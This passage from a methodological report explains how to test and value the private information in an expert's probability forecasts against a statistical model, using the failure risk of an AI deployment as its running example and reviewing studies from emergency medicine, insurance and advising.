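The remainder falls by 0.40 in every case. If departures have predicted nothing, all of the 0.40 moves into the shared-information part, and what looked like inside knowledge becomes a disagreement about weights. If departures matter as much as the expert thinks, the outcome model moves towards the expert and the gap shrinks. With a weight of 0.15, some of the 0.40 moves into the shared-information part and the rest comes off the gap. A remainder of 0.49 therefore depends on the list of cues as well as the expert. An auditor with a short list will find a lot of apparent private information, so the auditor needs to fix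 and publish the list before anyone computes the split.

If an omitted cue is correlated with a listed one, part of its effect is counted under the listed cue instead of in the remainder. Jann shows that when a wage regression leaves out sex, the weight on education shifts by the effect of sex times the covariance of sex and education, divided by the variance of education. In the audit, suppose each extra near miss goes with a 10-percentage-point higher chance that the safeguards team has left. Leaving out departures, which have a weight of 0.40, would then inflate the expert's weight on near misses by 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.04. With four near misses, the near-miss line would include 0.16 that belongs to the expert's reaction to departures.

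Correlation between listed cues is a separate problem, because it makes the split least reliable for deployments unlike the expert's earlier cases, which may be the ones that worry people most. Suppose the auditor also records customer complaints, and that in the earlier cases their number almost always equalled the number of near misses. Weights of 0.25 on near misses and zero on complaints then fit the expert's judgments about as well as weights of 0.10 and 0.15. For a deployment with four of each, both sets add 1.00 to the log-odds. For one with four near misses and no complaints, the first set adds 1.00 and the second only 0.40. Choosing the second would cut the shared-information part from 0.93 to 0.33 and raise the remainder from 0.49 to 1.09. Every field study that Karelaia and Hogarth classified had correlated cues, and in about half of them the correlation was high. An auditor can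 report one joint contribution for a group of such cues, but this solves the problem only for typical cases.

Leaving interactions out of the policy model makes the remainder look harder to explain than it is. Suppose the expert adds an extra 0.80 when a system can both move money and act without approval, and that each feature was independently present in half the earlier cases. The best-fitting weighted sum adds 0.40 to the weight of each feature and subtracts 0.20 from the starting level, for a total of 0.60 when both are present. The missing 0.20 ends up in the remainder for this deployment, although it comes entirely from recorded facts. Adding a cue for "both present" would raise the policy model's figure from 2.5% to 3%. If past failures showed no such interaction, the shared-information part would rise to 1.13 and the remainder would fall to 0.29.

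The split also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the policy model's estimate is halfway between 1% and 4%, so the shared-information part and the remainder are 1.5 points each. In log-odds, the shared-information part is two thirds of the gap. Both splits are correct, but a cue-by-cue breakdown in percentage points depends on the order of the steps. Switching the near-miss weight from the model's to the expert's adds 1.2 points if the auditor does it first and 1.4 if last. Jann recommends the wage method for continuous outcomes with no upper or lower limit, which include log-odds but not probabilities.

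A practical drawback of log-odds is that an answer of 0% has no finite value. Replacing it with 0.1% instead of 0.001% changes the log-odds by 4.6, more than three times the whole gap in the example, and a few such answers could dominate the expert's fitted weights. When the expert first says zero, the auditor should ask for a figure such as "1 in 50,000".

### Separating noise from stable judgment

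The remainder is often large. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test profiles whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. A weighted sum of the 11 test scores had an average correlation of 0.77 with a psychologist's ratings, which leaves about 41% of their variance unexplained. When Goldberg averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient, the correlation rose to 0.89 and the unexplained share fell to 21%. Goldberg attributed this increase to the removal of unreliability, but averaging across people also removes each person's stable quirks, so isolating noise requires the same person to judge the same case more than once.

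Doherty and colleagues skip this step. They use the share of variance that the cues leave unexplained to estimate "occasion noise", which is Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's term in *Noise* for variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to the next. But if an expert says 4% because they know about the departed safeguards team, and would say 4% again next month for the same reason, none of their remainder is occasion noise.

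Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, show how to repeat an estimate properly. Seven experienced software professionals estimated the hours needed for programming tasks in three sessions about a month apart. Six tasks appeared twice, hidden among 48 others so that nobody would recognise them. The higher of a person's two estimates exceeded the lower by 71% on average, with a median of 50%. One person estimated a task at 80 hours the first time and 30 the second.

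Their noise can be calculated from the published pairs by taking the logarithm of the second estimate divided by the first for each pair and squaring it. The 42 squares sum to 14.9. Dividing by twice the number of pairs, because both estimates in a pair are noisy, gives a variance of 0.177. Its square root is 0.42, so a typical estimate was off from that person's own average by a factor of about 1.5. For small probabilities, a factor of 1.5 in the probability is almost the same as a factor of 1.5 in the odds. If the risk expert were as noisy as the programmers, one standard deviation of noise would nearly equal the remainder of 0.49. But estimating hours is a different task, and the only real evidence of the expert's noise is the expert's own repeated estimates.

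Suppose the auditor slips the same deployment into three later sessions, and the expert, who first said 4%, now says 2.5%, 5% and 3%. The four answers have an average log-odds of −3.32, which corresponds to a probability of 3.5%. This average is 0.35 above the log-odds of the policy model's 2.5%, so the stable part of the remainder is 0.35, and the other 0.14 is noise in the first answer. The four answers have a standard deviation of 0.32, so their average has a standard error of 0.16. The stable part is therefore just over two standard errors from zero, before allowing for error in the policy model. A later section gives error bars for the whole split.

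An expert asked twice about a famous or alarming case will probably recognise it and answer from memory. The auditor can instead repeat other cases and use them to estimate the noise in this one. Suppose the expert's remainders across all cases have a variance of 0.36, and the repeats show a noise variance of 0.18. Half the variance is then stable, so the best guess for this deployment is that half of the 0.49, about 0.24, would persist if the expert were asked again. This assumes that the expert is about as noisy here as elsewhere, and that remainders average zero and are roughly normally distributed.

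Repeating the question has two further limits. If the expert learns something between sessions, the change in their answer is not noise. An answer can also be stable because it rests on a false rumour that the expert still believes at the next session.

### When the expert gives only one judgment

All of this requires a series of judgments, which experts may not have time to make. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) mentions a researcher who spent four months on the records of 25 people to decide which of them were most likely to commit suicide. With only one judgment, the auditor can't fit a policy model and has to ask the expert for more than the number itself. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that nobody can separate the private from the shared information in a prediction, so any weight a listener gives the prediction applies to both.

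The simplest approach is to ask the expert for the weights, but people describe their own weights badly. Doherty and colleagues report a study in which 42 university staff set salaries for 175 anonymous profiles and 40 of them also stated how much each factor counted. For all 40, weights fitted to some of their decisions predicted their other decisions better than their stated weights did. In another study, though, seven of 11 students picked out their own fitted weights from 40 sets, where a guess had about a one in 40 chance of being right. Doherty and colleagues compare this to recognising a photograph of one's own face without being able to describe it. An auditor might therefore show the expert several sets of weights, together with the probabilities they imply for familiar cases, and ask which looks right.

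An expert's stated weights may also refer to something other than the recorded cues. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in chatbot answers with how they rated 29,347 answers. People who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it, but not to answers that scored higher on a text measure meant to capture it. Concrete requests were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers did put less weight on length. An expert who says that "operational discipline" matters may likewise not mean the count of near misses, so the auditor should ask about the count. Chen and colleagues also found that a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate individual weights well, which suggests that a policy model should not be fitted to a handful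 of cases.

An expert's stated weights can still be useful for prediction even if the expert has poor self-knowledge. According to *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, even models with intuitive or equal weights predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. But an audit has to find the weights the expert actually used, which may differ from weights that predict failures well.

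A second approach is to ask the expert for a probability with one cue changed. If the expert would say 1.5% had there been no near misses, near misses add 1.01 to the expert's log-odds, compared with 0.20 in the outcome model. This estimates the weight the expert gave the cue in this case without asking for it directly. But each contribution estimated this way is the difference between two noisy answers, and with noise like the programmers', it would have a standard deviation of 0.59. The expert may also picture a deployment without near misses as better run in other ways, and so include the effects of cues that were meant to stay fixed. If cues interact, their separate contributions will not sum to their combined effect.

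An auditor can split the gap by asking the expert what probability they would give a deployment with exactly these cues if they knew nothing else about it. An answer of 2.5% would give the 0.93 and 0.49 directly. But the expert has to set aside everything else they know, which may be hard if they have just heard that the safeguards team left.

The third possibility is to ask for written reasons. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models each expert's belief as a sum of pieces of information, some of which other experts also hold. A probability reveals only the total, but written reasons let a listener identify the pieces and discount those already known. Writing reasons takes effort, and an expert paid only for improving the forecast has no motive to supply them. The paper proves that giving honest reasons is an equilibrium if the person collecting the forecasts commits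 in advance to ignoring forecasts that come without reasons. The proof assumes ideal reasoners who know exactly what their beliefs consist of. In the chatbot data, however, people's reasons for preferring an answer matched their impressions of it better than they matched its measured features.

An expert's reasons are most useful for finding cues that the auditor forgot. If the expert says "The safeguards team has left," the auditor can look that up and add it to the list, but still won't know whether it raised the estimate by 0.1 or by the full 0.49. To find out, the auditor can go back to the conditional question and ask what estimate the expert would have given if the team had stayed.

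## Testing and valuing what the expert knows beyond the model

In the running example, the expert's log-odds are 0.49 above the policy model's, and about 0.35 of that 0.49 persists when the auditor repeats the question. But a persistent difference may still rest on a false rumour. It is private information only if differences like it help predict which deployments fail. To check this, the auditor needs past cases with known outcomes.

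### The null hypothesis

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turn the question into a statistical test. Let X be the recorded cues, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's forecast. The null hypothesis is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that among cases with the same cues, the forecast and the outcome are independent. Suppose 50 deployments have identical cues, and the expert gave half of them a 4% chance of failure and the other half 1%. Under the null hypothesis, both halves are equally likely to fail. If the 4% half is in fact more likely to fail, the expert has probably picked up something that the cues leave out. Any model limited to those cues must give all 50 deployments the same probability. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore shows that the expert has something to add to every such model, not just to the one the auditor fitted.

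Comparing cases with the same cues also avoids a weakness of the residual correlation C, which can be large for an expert who merely knows a rule for combining the recorded cues. That expert rates any two deployments with the same cues equally, so the null hypothesis holds.

An auditor can also compare cases to which the outcome model gives the same probability, even if their cues differ. This is easier, but rejecting the null hypothesis then shows only that the expert adds something to this particular model. The expert could simply be weighting the recorded cues better than the model does. A later section discusses this source of false positives.

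### Swapping forecasts between matched cases

Alur and colleagues call their test ExpertTest. It has four steps:

1. Choose a number of separate pairs of cases whose cues are as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two forecasts and leave the cues and outcomes alone.
3. Calculate the total loss of the forecasts in the new dataset, using the Brier score or another measure of error.
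4. Repeat this many times, and find the share of the new datasets that have a lower loss than the real one, breaking ties at random.

If the null hypothesis is true and the cues match exactly, it is random which of the two forecasts went with which case. The real dataset is then one more random arrangement, and its loss is equally likely to have any rank among the others. If only 1% of the random arrangements have a lower loss, the expert would do this well by chance about one time in a hundred.

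Swapping the forecasts within a pair leaves the total loss unchanged when both cases have the same outcome, so only pairs with different outcomes count. Suppose the expert gave a 4% chance of failure to a deployment that failed and 1% to its match, which did not. Swapping raises the Brier loss by twice the difference between the forecasts, or 0.06. It raises the logarithmic loss by the difference in log-odds, or 1.42. The logarithmic score is therefore the natural choice for small probabilities.

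The test can reject a true null hypothesis too often if the matches are imperfect. Alur and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often this happens. It is the sum of the significance level the auditor chose, a small allowance for the limited number of random datasets, and a penalty for bad matches. When two cases have identical cues, the two forecasts are equally likely to fall either way round, so swapping with a probability of one half is exactly right. When the cues differ, the correct probability may not be one half. If ε is the largest departure from one half in any pair and L is the number of pairs, the penalty is

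1 − (1 − ε)^L.

With 500 pairs, an ε of 0.0001 adds about five percentage points to the limit, and an ε of 0.001 adds 39. These are worst-case figures, and the actual error rate may be much lower. More pairs give the test more power but force the auditor to accept worse matches, so adding pairs does not always improve the test. The auditor cannot calculate ε without knowing how the expert forms forecasts. Alur and colleagues show that this increase in the limit disappears in large samples if the expert treats nearly identical cases in nearly the same way and the auditor chooses a suitable number of pairs.

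### The emergency-room study

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The physician must decide whether to admit them. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine patient characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It leaves out things a physician might learn by talking to the patient, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse.

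The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Alur and colleagues treated admission as a forecast of an adverse outcome, which they defined as an urgent intervention to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of an initial discharge. Physicians admitted 86% of the patients, and about 42% of all patients had an adverse outcome.

| Pairs | Swaps that raise the loss | Swaps that lower the loss | p-value |
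|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

The patients in each pair had identical values on all nine characteristics, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row. The test uses only the 23 of the 500 pairs in which the physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. In 21 of these, the admitted patient had the adverse outcome. If the decisions contained no information beyond the nine characteristics, the admitted and discharged patients would be equally likely to have it, and the chance of the discharged patient having it in two or fewer of the 23 pairs would be about 1 in 30,000. Swapping the decisions in such a pair adds or removes both one missed case and one needless admission, so the result does not depend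 on which mistake is worse.

The ratio of 21 to 2 also roughly measures how much the physicians knew. It implies that, among patients with the same characteristics, the odds of an adverse outcome were about ten times as high for those admitted as for those discharged, a difference of 2.35 in log-odds. Because there are so few informative pairs, the 95% interval is wide, from about 2.5 to 45 times.

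The test cannot identify the source of this information. If one hospital admits more patients than the others and also intervenes more readily, admissions will predict interventions even if no physician has any insight into individual patients. An auditor using data from several hospitals should therefore match patients within each one. Admission may also itself make an intervention more likely. Alur and colleagues expect this to matter less here because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the intervention, and because readmissions reveal many of the mistaken discharges.

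### Why a less accurate expert can still add information

The physicians' decisions were correct for 55% of the patients, while admitting everyone with a risk score above 7 would have been correct for 79%. Part of the difference comes from counting an unnecessary admission and a missed adverse outcome as equal mistakes. The physicians admitted 99% of the patients who had adverse outcomes, but the rule with a threshold of 7 would have admitted only 73% of them. Lowering the threshold to zero would have matched the physicians' 99% and been correct for 53% of all patients, about the same as the physicians. A threshold of 1 would have admitted 98% of the patients who had adverse outcomes and been correct for 60% of all patients.

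An expert can also have useful information that the model lacks, yet be less accurate than the model by any reasonable measure because they use the recorded cues badly. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who responds only to the signs of two numbers. In a simple version, the outcome is X + U, where X is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and U is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The model uses only X and predicts X, so its mean squared error is 1. The expert sees both numbers but treats every positive X as 1 and every negative X as −1, then adds U. The expert's mean squared error is 2, and the best rescaling of the forecasts only reduces it to 1.5. But someone with both X and the expert's forecast could work out U and predict every outcome exactly.

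If the auditor compared only accuracy, the model would score better and the organisation might stop asking the expert. The organisation would then lose the expert's information about U, which no improvement to a model based on X could replace.

### Stated probabilities as noisy measures of belief

Economists have tested for private information with regressions instead of matched pairs. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, argues that insurers refuse applicants with certain health conditions, instead of charging them more, because these applicants know things about their own risk that the insurer cannot see. For example, someone who has had a stroke knows whether their children would look after them at home. At any price based on average risk, people who know they are likely to claim would buy the insurance and the others would not.

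The data came from the 1993–2008 waves of the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. Respondents gave the percentage chance that they would move to a nursing home within five years, that their health would limit their work within ten years, and that they would live to a certain age, usually 10 to 15 years away. Later waves recorded what happened. Hendren also assembled the facts that insurers use to set prices and used underwriting guidelines to identify respondents insurers would reject.

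Hendren treated each stated probability as a noisy measure of a belief, because many people answered 0, 50 or 100 and few of them can have been certain. The method makes two assumptions. The first is that an answer contains no information about the loss beyond what is in the belief and the recorded facts. Then if the answers help predict losses after allowing for the recorded facts, the beliefs must do so too. The second is that beliefs are right on average, so that 20% of the people who believe they have a 20% chance of a loss go on to suffer one. Under both assumptions, the spread of predictions based on the answers is a lower bound on the spread of the beliefs.

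To measure this spread, Hendren starts with each person and takes the average risk of everyone who has the same recorded facts and at least as high a risk, then subtracts the person's own risk. The measure is the average of these differences over all people. In the earlier example, the model gives every deployment a 1% chance of failure, but a fifth of them really carry 4% and the rest 0.25%. The difference is 0.75 percentage points for the low-risk deployments and zero for the high-risk ones, so the average is 0.6 points. If an expert knows which deployments are which but gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, the same calculation based on the expert's answers gives 0.3 points. Noise in the answers therefore hides half of what the expert knows, but it wouldn't make an expert who knows nothing extra appear to know something.

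The method uses only the relation between answers and losses, so the result does not change if an expert's percentages are all three times too high.

| Insurance | Rejected people who had the loss | Lower bound, rejected | Lower bound, others | Markup needed, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 22.5% | 3.6 points | 0.5 points | 82% |
| Disability | 44.1% | 5.1 points | 2.4 points | 66% |
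| Life | 57.2% | 5.9 points | 2.5 points | 42% |

All three lower bounds for the rejected group have p-values below 0.001, and none of the lower bounds for the group insurers would accept differs significantly from zero. The difference between the two groups is clear for long-term care and life insurance but not significant for disability insurance, where the group insurers would accept had only 763 observations.

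The last column shows the markup over the fair price that rejected applicants would have to be willing to pay before a market could exist. The markup comes from dividing the odds for the average risk of everyone at least as risky as the applicant by the applicant's own odds. On the scale used in the audit, a markup of 82% is 0.60 in log-odds. These figures are less secure than the lower bounds because they require further assumptions about how people's answers differ from their beliefs.

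The evidence is strongest for long-term care. The sample includes 11,259 observations of people whom insurers would reject, and the survey recorded nearly everything the insurers use. For life and disability insurance, companies sometimes order blood and urine tests that the survey did not include, so they may already know some of what looks private. People with insurance might enter nursing homes because someone else is paying, but when Hendren excluded people with long-term care insurance or Medicaid, the lower bound fell only from 3.6 to 3.5 points.

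Insurers refuse long-term care applicants over 80 regardless of their health, which allowed another check. Among people with no other reason for rejection, answers began to predict nursing home entry at about that age. Hendren concludes that healthy people have similar risks, whereas sick people's risks differ in ways an insurer cannot observe. If this also holds for deployments, an expert's private information may mostly concern troubled ones, and a test on ordinary deployments could miss it.

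Agreement between stated probabilities and past events is weaker evidence of knowledge beyond the model. Kettlewell (2021), in *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use*, compared the probabilities stated by 1,528 Australian adults with their past use of health services and found similar patterns. But a model can include past use as a predictor, so the agreement does not show that people know anything the model leaves out.

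### How much the information is worth

A significant test shows that private information exists, not that it is useful. To value it, an auditor can calculate how much better someone could do with both forecasts than with the model's alone. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, define this as

value of the expert's forecast = R(model and expert) − R(model)

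where R is the highest expected payoff that anyone could achieve with that information. The payoff can be a forecasting score or the money saved by a decision. The comparison has to include the model, because two pieces of information can each be worthless alone and valuable together. In their example, the outcome depends on whether two random bits differ. Either bit alone says nothing about the outcome, but both together determine it.

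An expert's information can look negligible under the Brier score but substantial under logarithmic loss. In the earlier example, the model gives each deployment a 1% chance of failure, and the expert can tell the 4% cases from the 0.25% cases. Adding the expert's forecasts reduces the expected Brier score from 0.0099 to 0.0097, or about 2%, and the expected logarithmic loss from 0.056 to 0.048, or about 15%.

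Valuing the expert's forecasts in money avoids the choice of score but requires a specific decision. Suppose an inspection costs $50,000 and prevents a failure that would cost $2 million. With the model alone, the expected loss is $20,000 per deployment, so the company would not inspect. With the expert's forecasts, it would inspect only the fifth of deployments that carry a 4% risk, and the average cost of inspections and failures would fall to $14,000 per deployment. The forecasts are therefore worth $6,000 per deployment. If an inspection cost $100,000, the company would inspect nothing with or without the forecasts, so they would be worth nothing.

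An auditor can estimate the value from data by fitting one model that predicts outcomes from the first forecast alone and another that uses both forecasts, then taking the difference in their average payoffs. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure and recommends cross-validation, which tests each model on cases not used to fit it. Without cross-validation, even a useless forecast would seem to help. Fitting the models also corrects forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, so the estimate reflects what an ideal user could get from the expert's numbers, not how good the numbers are as they stand.

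Their main experiment instead measured the value that a model adds to people's judgments. They asked 421 people to guess the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, before and after seeing an AI prediction. The two AI models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but one of them used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. By the calculation above, this model could reduce the error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of people's own guesses, more than twice the 2.0 points for the other model.

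People achieved little of that difference in practice. Their errors fell by 6.2 points with the more informative model and 6.0 with the other, and the uncertainty intervals overlap. Both reductions can exceed the calculated values because they are measured from people's raw guesses rather than from the best use of those guesses. The gap was larger when the researchers added an explanation highlighting where the model could add information. Errors then fell by 6.9 points with the more informative model and 5.3 with the other.

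Guo and colleagues found the same difference between having information and using it in two tasks. In X-ray diagnosis, they compared radiologists' reports with each of five image models, and each contained useful information that the other lacked. In detecting faked videos, an AI model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value. People's judgments contained about 15% without the AI's predictions and only 30% with them. An organisation that wants the benefit of both forecasts can therefore collect the expert's estimate before the expert sees the model's output, then combine the two by formula. It should not simply show the expert the output and ask for a final answer.

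### Combining the forecasts

A simple formula keeps the outcome model's weights and adds a fraction of the expert's remainder:

L(combined) = L(outcome model) + c × remainder

L is again log-odds, and the auditor estimates c from past cases by logistic regression. A c of zero means the remainders had no predictive value in those cases, while a c of 1 means the auditor can add them in full. In the running example, the outcome model gives 1% and the remainder is 0.49, so the combined estimate is 1.3% if c is 0.5 and 1.6% if c is 1. Both are well below the expert's 4% because the formula leaves out the expert's weights on the recorded cues.

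Noise in the remainders reduces c. If half their variance is noise and the other half is fully justified, c will be about 0.5. A low c can therefore mean that the expert knows little beyond the model or that their answers are inconsistent. In the second case, averaging repeated answers would improve the combination.

Estimating c requires outcomes. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study when it is safe to use a second forecast without knowing how closely it follows the truth. They describe a person who has a forecast and receives another from an AI system, but the mathematics also applies to an auditor who has a tested model and an untested expert.

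If the auditor knows how both forecasts and the truth vary together, any information in the expert's forecast that the model's forecast lacks can improve a combination of the two. But the forecasts may share errors, for example because the model and the expert both rely on logs that omit many near misses. When the errors are strongly correlated, the best combination may subtract part of the expert's forecast, because that forecast then serves mainly as a measure of the model's error. An auditor who doesn't know how closely the expert's forecast follows the truth can't tell whether to add or subtract it.

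Byun and Wilder work out exactly when adding is safe. They assume normally distributed errors, a first forecast that the user has already calibrated, and squared error as the loss. A rule that adds some of the second forecast is then certain to improve on the first alone if and only if

g < d × n

- g is the largest covariance between the two forecasts' errors that the user cannot rule out.
- d is the smallest covariance between the second forecast and the truth that the user is willing to assume.
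- n is the share of the first forecast's variance that is error.

If d is 0.2, g must be below 0.1 when half the first forecast's variance is error, and below 0.02 when only a tenth is. The better the model is, the less shared error an auditor can accept when adding an untested expert. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive d is enough.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963. Combining the two sets of forecasts gave a mean squared error of 0.154, the same as the calibrated human forecasts alone. On 43 social science survey experiments, where forecasters predicted the size of an effect, the correlation was 0.216 and combining reduced the error by about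 3%. Instructing the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation on the survey experiments to −0.338 and doubled the reduction in error to about 6%. That was the only one of 12 pairings of task and instruction that made the correlation negative.

The correlation of 0.963 needs careful reading because, on a yes-or-no question, both errors contain the same outcome and so are correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Among the deployments with risks of 4% and 0.25%, a model that always gives 1% and an expert who states every risk correctly would have an error correlation of 0.99. For rare events, an auditor can't use the raw correlation of errors to decide whether the expert adds anything. The better evidence from ForecastBench is that combining the forecasts brought no gain, although Byun and Wilder used a cautious combining rule designed to avoid harm,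 and a rule fitted to past outcomes might do better.

### When forecasts change the outcome

Everything so far assumes that the forecast does not affect what happens, but people usually commission forecasts of disasters to prevent them. Suppose 1,000 deployments have the same cues, and an expert correctly identifies 200 that have a 4% risk of failure, while the other 800 have a 0.25% risk. If the operators ignore the warnings, about eight of the 200 will fail and two of the 800. If they respond with repairs that cut the risk to 0.1%, the flagged deployments will fail less often than the others, and the expert will seem to have been wrong. If the repairs cut the risk to 0.25%, the same as the others, the forecasts will seem to contain no information.

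Warnings can also make an expert's forecasts look better than they are. A warning may lead to closer monitoring, which finds failures that would have gone unrecorded without it. The forecasts then predict recorded failures, even if the forecasts are unrelated to how often failures actually occur.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to a setting where experts aim to change the outcome. At Georgia State University, specially trained advisors used an algorithm that identified students at risk from administrative records. At each meeting, the advisors recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention they had used, such as recommending a schedule or referring the student to career counselling. Schechtman and colleagues paired students with similar records and swapped the advisors' actions instead of forecasts. They checked whether the real actions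 predicted high grades, or enrolment in the following term, better than the swapped ones did. They tested for negative relationships as well as positive ones, because advisors may give the most help to students they expect to struggle.

The analysis covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. After correction for multiple tests, five kinds of intervention were significantly associated with an outcome, though all the corrected p-values were between 0.04 and 0.05. Developing a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a schedule with staying enrolled. Arranging an appointment, correcting a schedule and discussing problems with progress towards a degree were associated with lower grades. These five made up 67% of all the interventions, a share that Schechtman and colleagues describe as potentially expert. That count is generous because it includes every use of the five.

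For Schechtman and colleagues, an action shows expertise only if it helps the student, the advisor chose it because of something outside the records, and that same factor makes the action more helpful. They prove that data on records, actions and outcomes can never establish this alone, because the same data can arise with or without expertise. If there is expertise, actions and outcomes will be related unless two effects happen to cancel, but they can also be related without it. For example, students who intend to stay may be more likely to ask for help with their schedules, which would create a relationship even if the advice had no effect.

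Schechtman and colleagues therefore also read the advisors' notes, which mentioned personal circumstances, money problems and other facts missing from the records. One student had a medical condition that made walking long distances impossible, so the advisor made a schedule with classrooms close together. Notes like this show that advisors used private information, but not how much it improved the results.

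Unlike the advisors, an auditor of risk forecasts can have the expert submit sealed forecasts, which operators do not see until the outcomes are known. This prevents operators from acting on the forecasts and changing the outcomes, but withholding a forecast may be indefensible when the expert expects a severe failure. A compromise is to ask for the chance of failure if nobody responds to the forecast, record every response, and test the forecast only on deployments where operators did not respond. Those deployments may still be unusual, since operators had a reason to leave them alone.

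### Missing outcomes and missing matches

A forecast can also prevent the auditor from seeing the outcome. Universities learn the grades only of the applicants they admit, and a company learns the failure rate only of the systems it launches. Suppose the company cancels every deployment to which the expert gives a 4% risk. The remaining deployments all have a forecast of 0.25%, so swapping forecasts between them changes nothing. The test then detects no private information, although the company uses the expert's private information every time it cancels a launch. The emergency-room study largely avoided this problem because the hospitals could see whether discharged patients came back. For deployments, the most useful cases are those where the company overruled the expert or decided before hearing the forecast.

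Matching becomes difficult as the number of cues grows. Ten yes-or-no cues have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. The emergency-room study found more than 1,500 identical pairs among its 3,617 patients, partly because it used a risk score that reduces measurements such as blood pressure to a few levels. An auditor with 200 deployments and 20 cues may find no identical pairs. Recording the cues more coarsely produces more matches, but the expert may then respond to differences that are in the original records, and the auditor will mistake this for private information.

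Alur and colleagues acknowledge that ExpertTest does not suit large numbers of cues. They suggest fitting one model with the expert's forecast and one without it, then checking which predicts new cases better. This comparison uses every case but does not give a p-value with as clear a meaning as ExpertTest's. They also cite a proof that no test of this kind can work in all settings, so every method must assume something about how smoothly forecasts or outcomes vary with the cues.

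Rare outcomes leave few informative pairs even when matches are plentiful. A pair is informative only if it contains one failure and one success and the expert gave the two deployments different forecasts. With 20 failures in 2,000 deployment-years, at most 20 pairs can be informative. A test with so few pairs can easily miss real private information. Schechtman and colleagues found the same loss of power for rare outcomes and for rarely used interventions. A later section covers how many events are enough.

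The auditor can at least avoid losing failures to poor matches by starting with each failure and pairing it with the most similar deployment that did not fail, rather than pairing all the deployments. This does not bias the test, provided that nobody uses the expert's forecasts to choose the pairs.

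## When several experts disagree with the model together

Suppose ten experts assess the deployment, and all ten put the chance of failure near 4% while the model's estimate is 1%. The reason the ten agree determines how much more weight a regulator should give their estimates than a single expert's 4%.

The experts may agree with each other because they all give near misses more weight than the model does. In that case, their agreement gives the regulator no information about the deployment that isn't already in the model. An auditor should therefore set aside the part of each expert's disagreement that comes from weighing shared information differently. In the running example, that leaves a stable remainder of 0.35 per expert.

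Suppose each expert has evidence, missing from the model, that fully justifies their remainder. If all ten got that evidence from the same report, it counts once and raises the model's 1% to 1.4%. If each has a different piece of evidence, and the pieces are independent given the outcome, the remainders add up to 3.5 in log-odds and raise the 1% to 25%.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below assume that the experts weigh the cues exactly as the model does. The whole gap between 1% and 4% then comes from evidence the model lacks.

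### Forecasts as subsets of the evidence

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should put the probability that the coin has two heads at 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3, the right combined forecast is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips of the same coin. With ten forecasters and ten separate flips, it would be 1,024/1,025. The individual forecasts are 2/3 in every case, so nobody can combine them correctly without knowing what evidence they share.

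Their partial information framework generalises the example. Each forecaster uses some subset of the evidence and reports the correct probability given that subset, so every forecaster is calibrated. Forecasts differ only because the subsets differ. A subset contains only the evidence the forecaster uses, so if someone predicts elections from the economy alone, their subset contains only economic evidence, whatever else they have read.

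The average of calibrated forecasts is usually too cautious, because it doesn't add up what the forecasters separately know. Forecasting researchers correct for this by "extremizing", which means making the average more extreme. Averaging is the natural way to combine forecasts under the older approach, which treats them as noisy readings of a single true probability.

Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) prove in *Partial Information Framework* that the variance of a calibrated forecaster's predictions reflects how much evidence the forecaster uses, and they interpret the covariance between two such forecasters' predictions as the overlap in their evidence. An auditor could estimate both from a series of cases without waiting for outcomes. The method fails if the forecasts are noisy, because noise also increases the variance, and a rumour that both experts believe increases the covariance.

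### The Gaussian version

In the Gaussian version of the framework, all the evidence about an event forms a pool of size 1. Each piece counts for or against the event, and their total has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The event happens if the total exceeds a threshold. Expert i sees the sum of the pieces in a share δᵢ of the pool, and experts i and j have a share ρᵢⱼ in common. For two experts, the covariance matrix is

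| | Whole pool | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1 | δ₁ | δ₂ |
| Expert 1 | δ₁ | δ₁ | ρ₁₂ |
| Expert 2 | δ₂ | ρ₁₂ | δ₂ |

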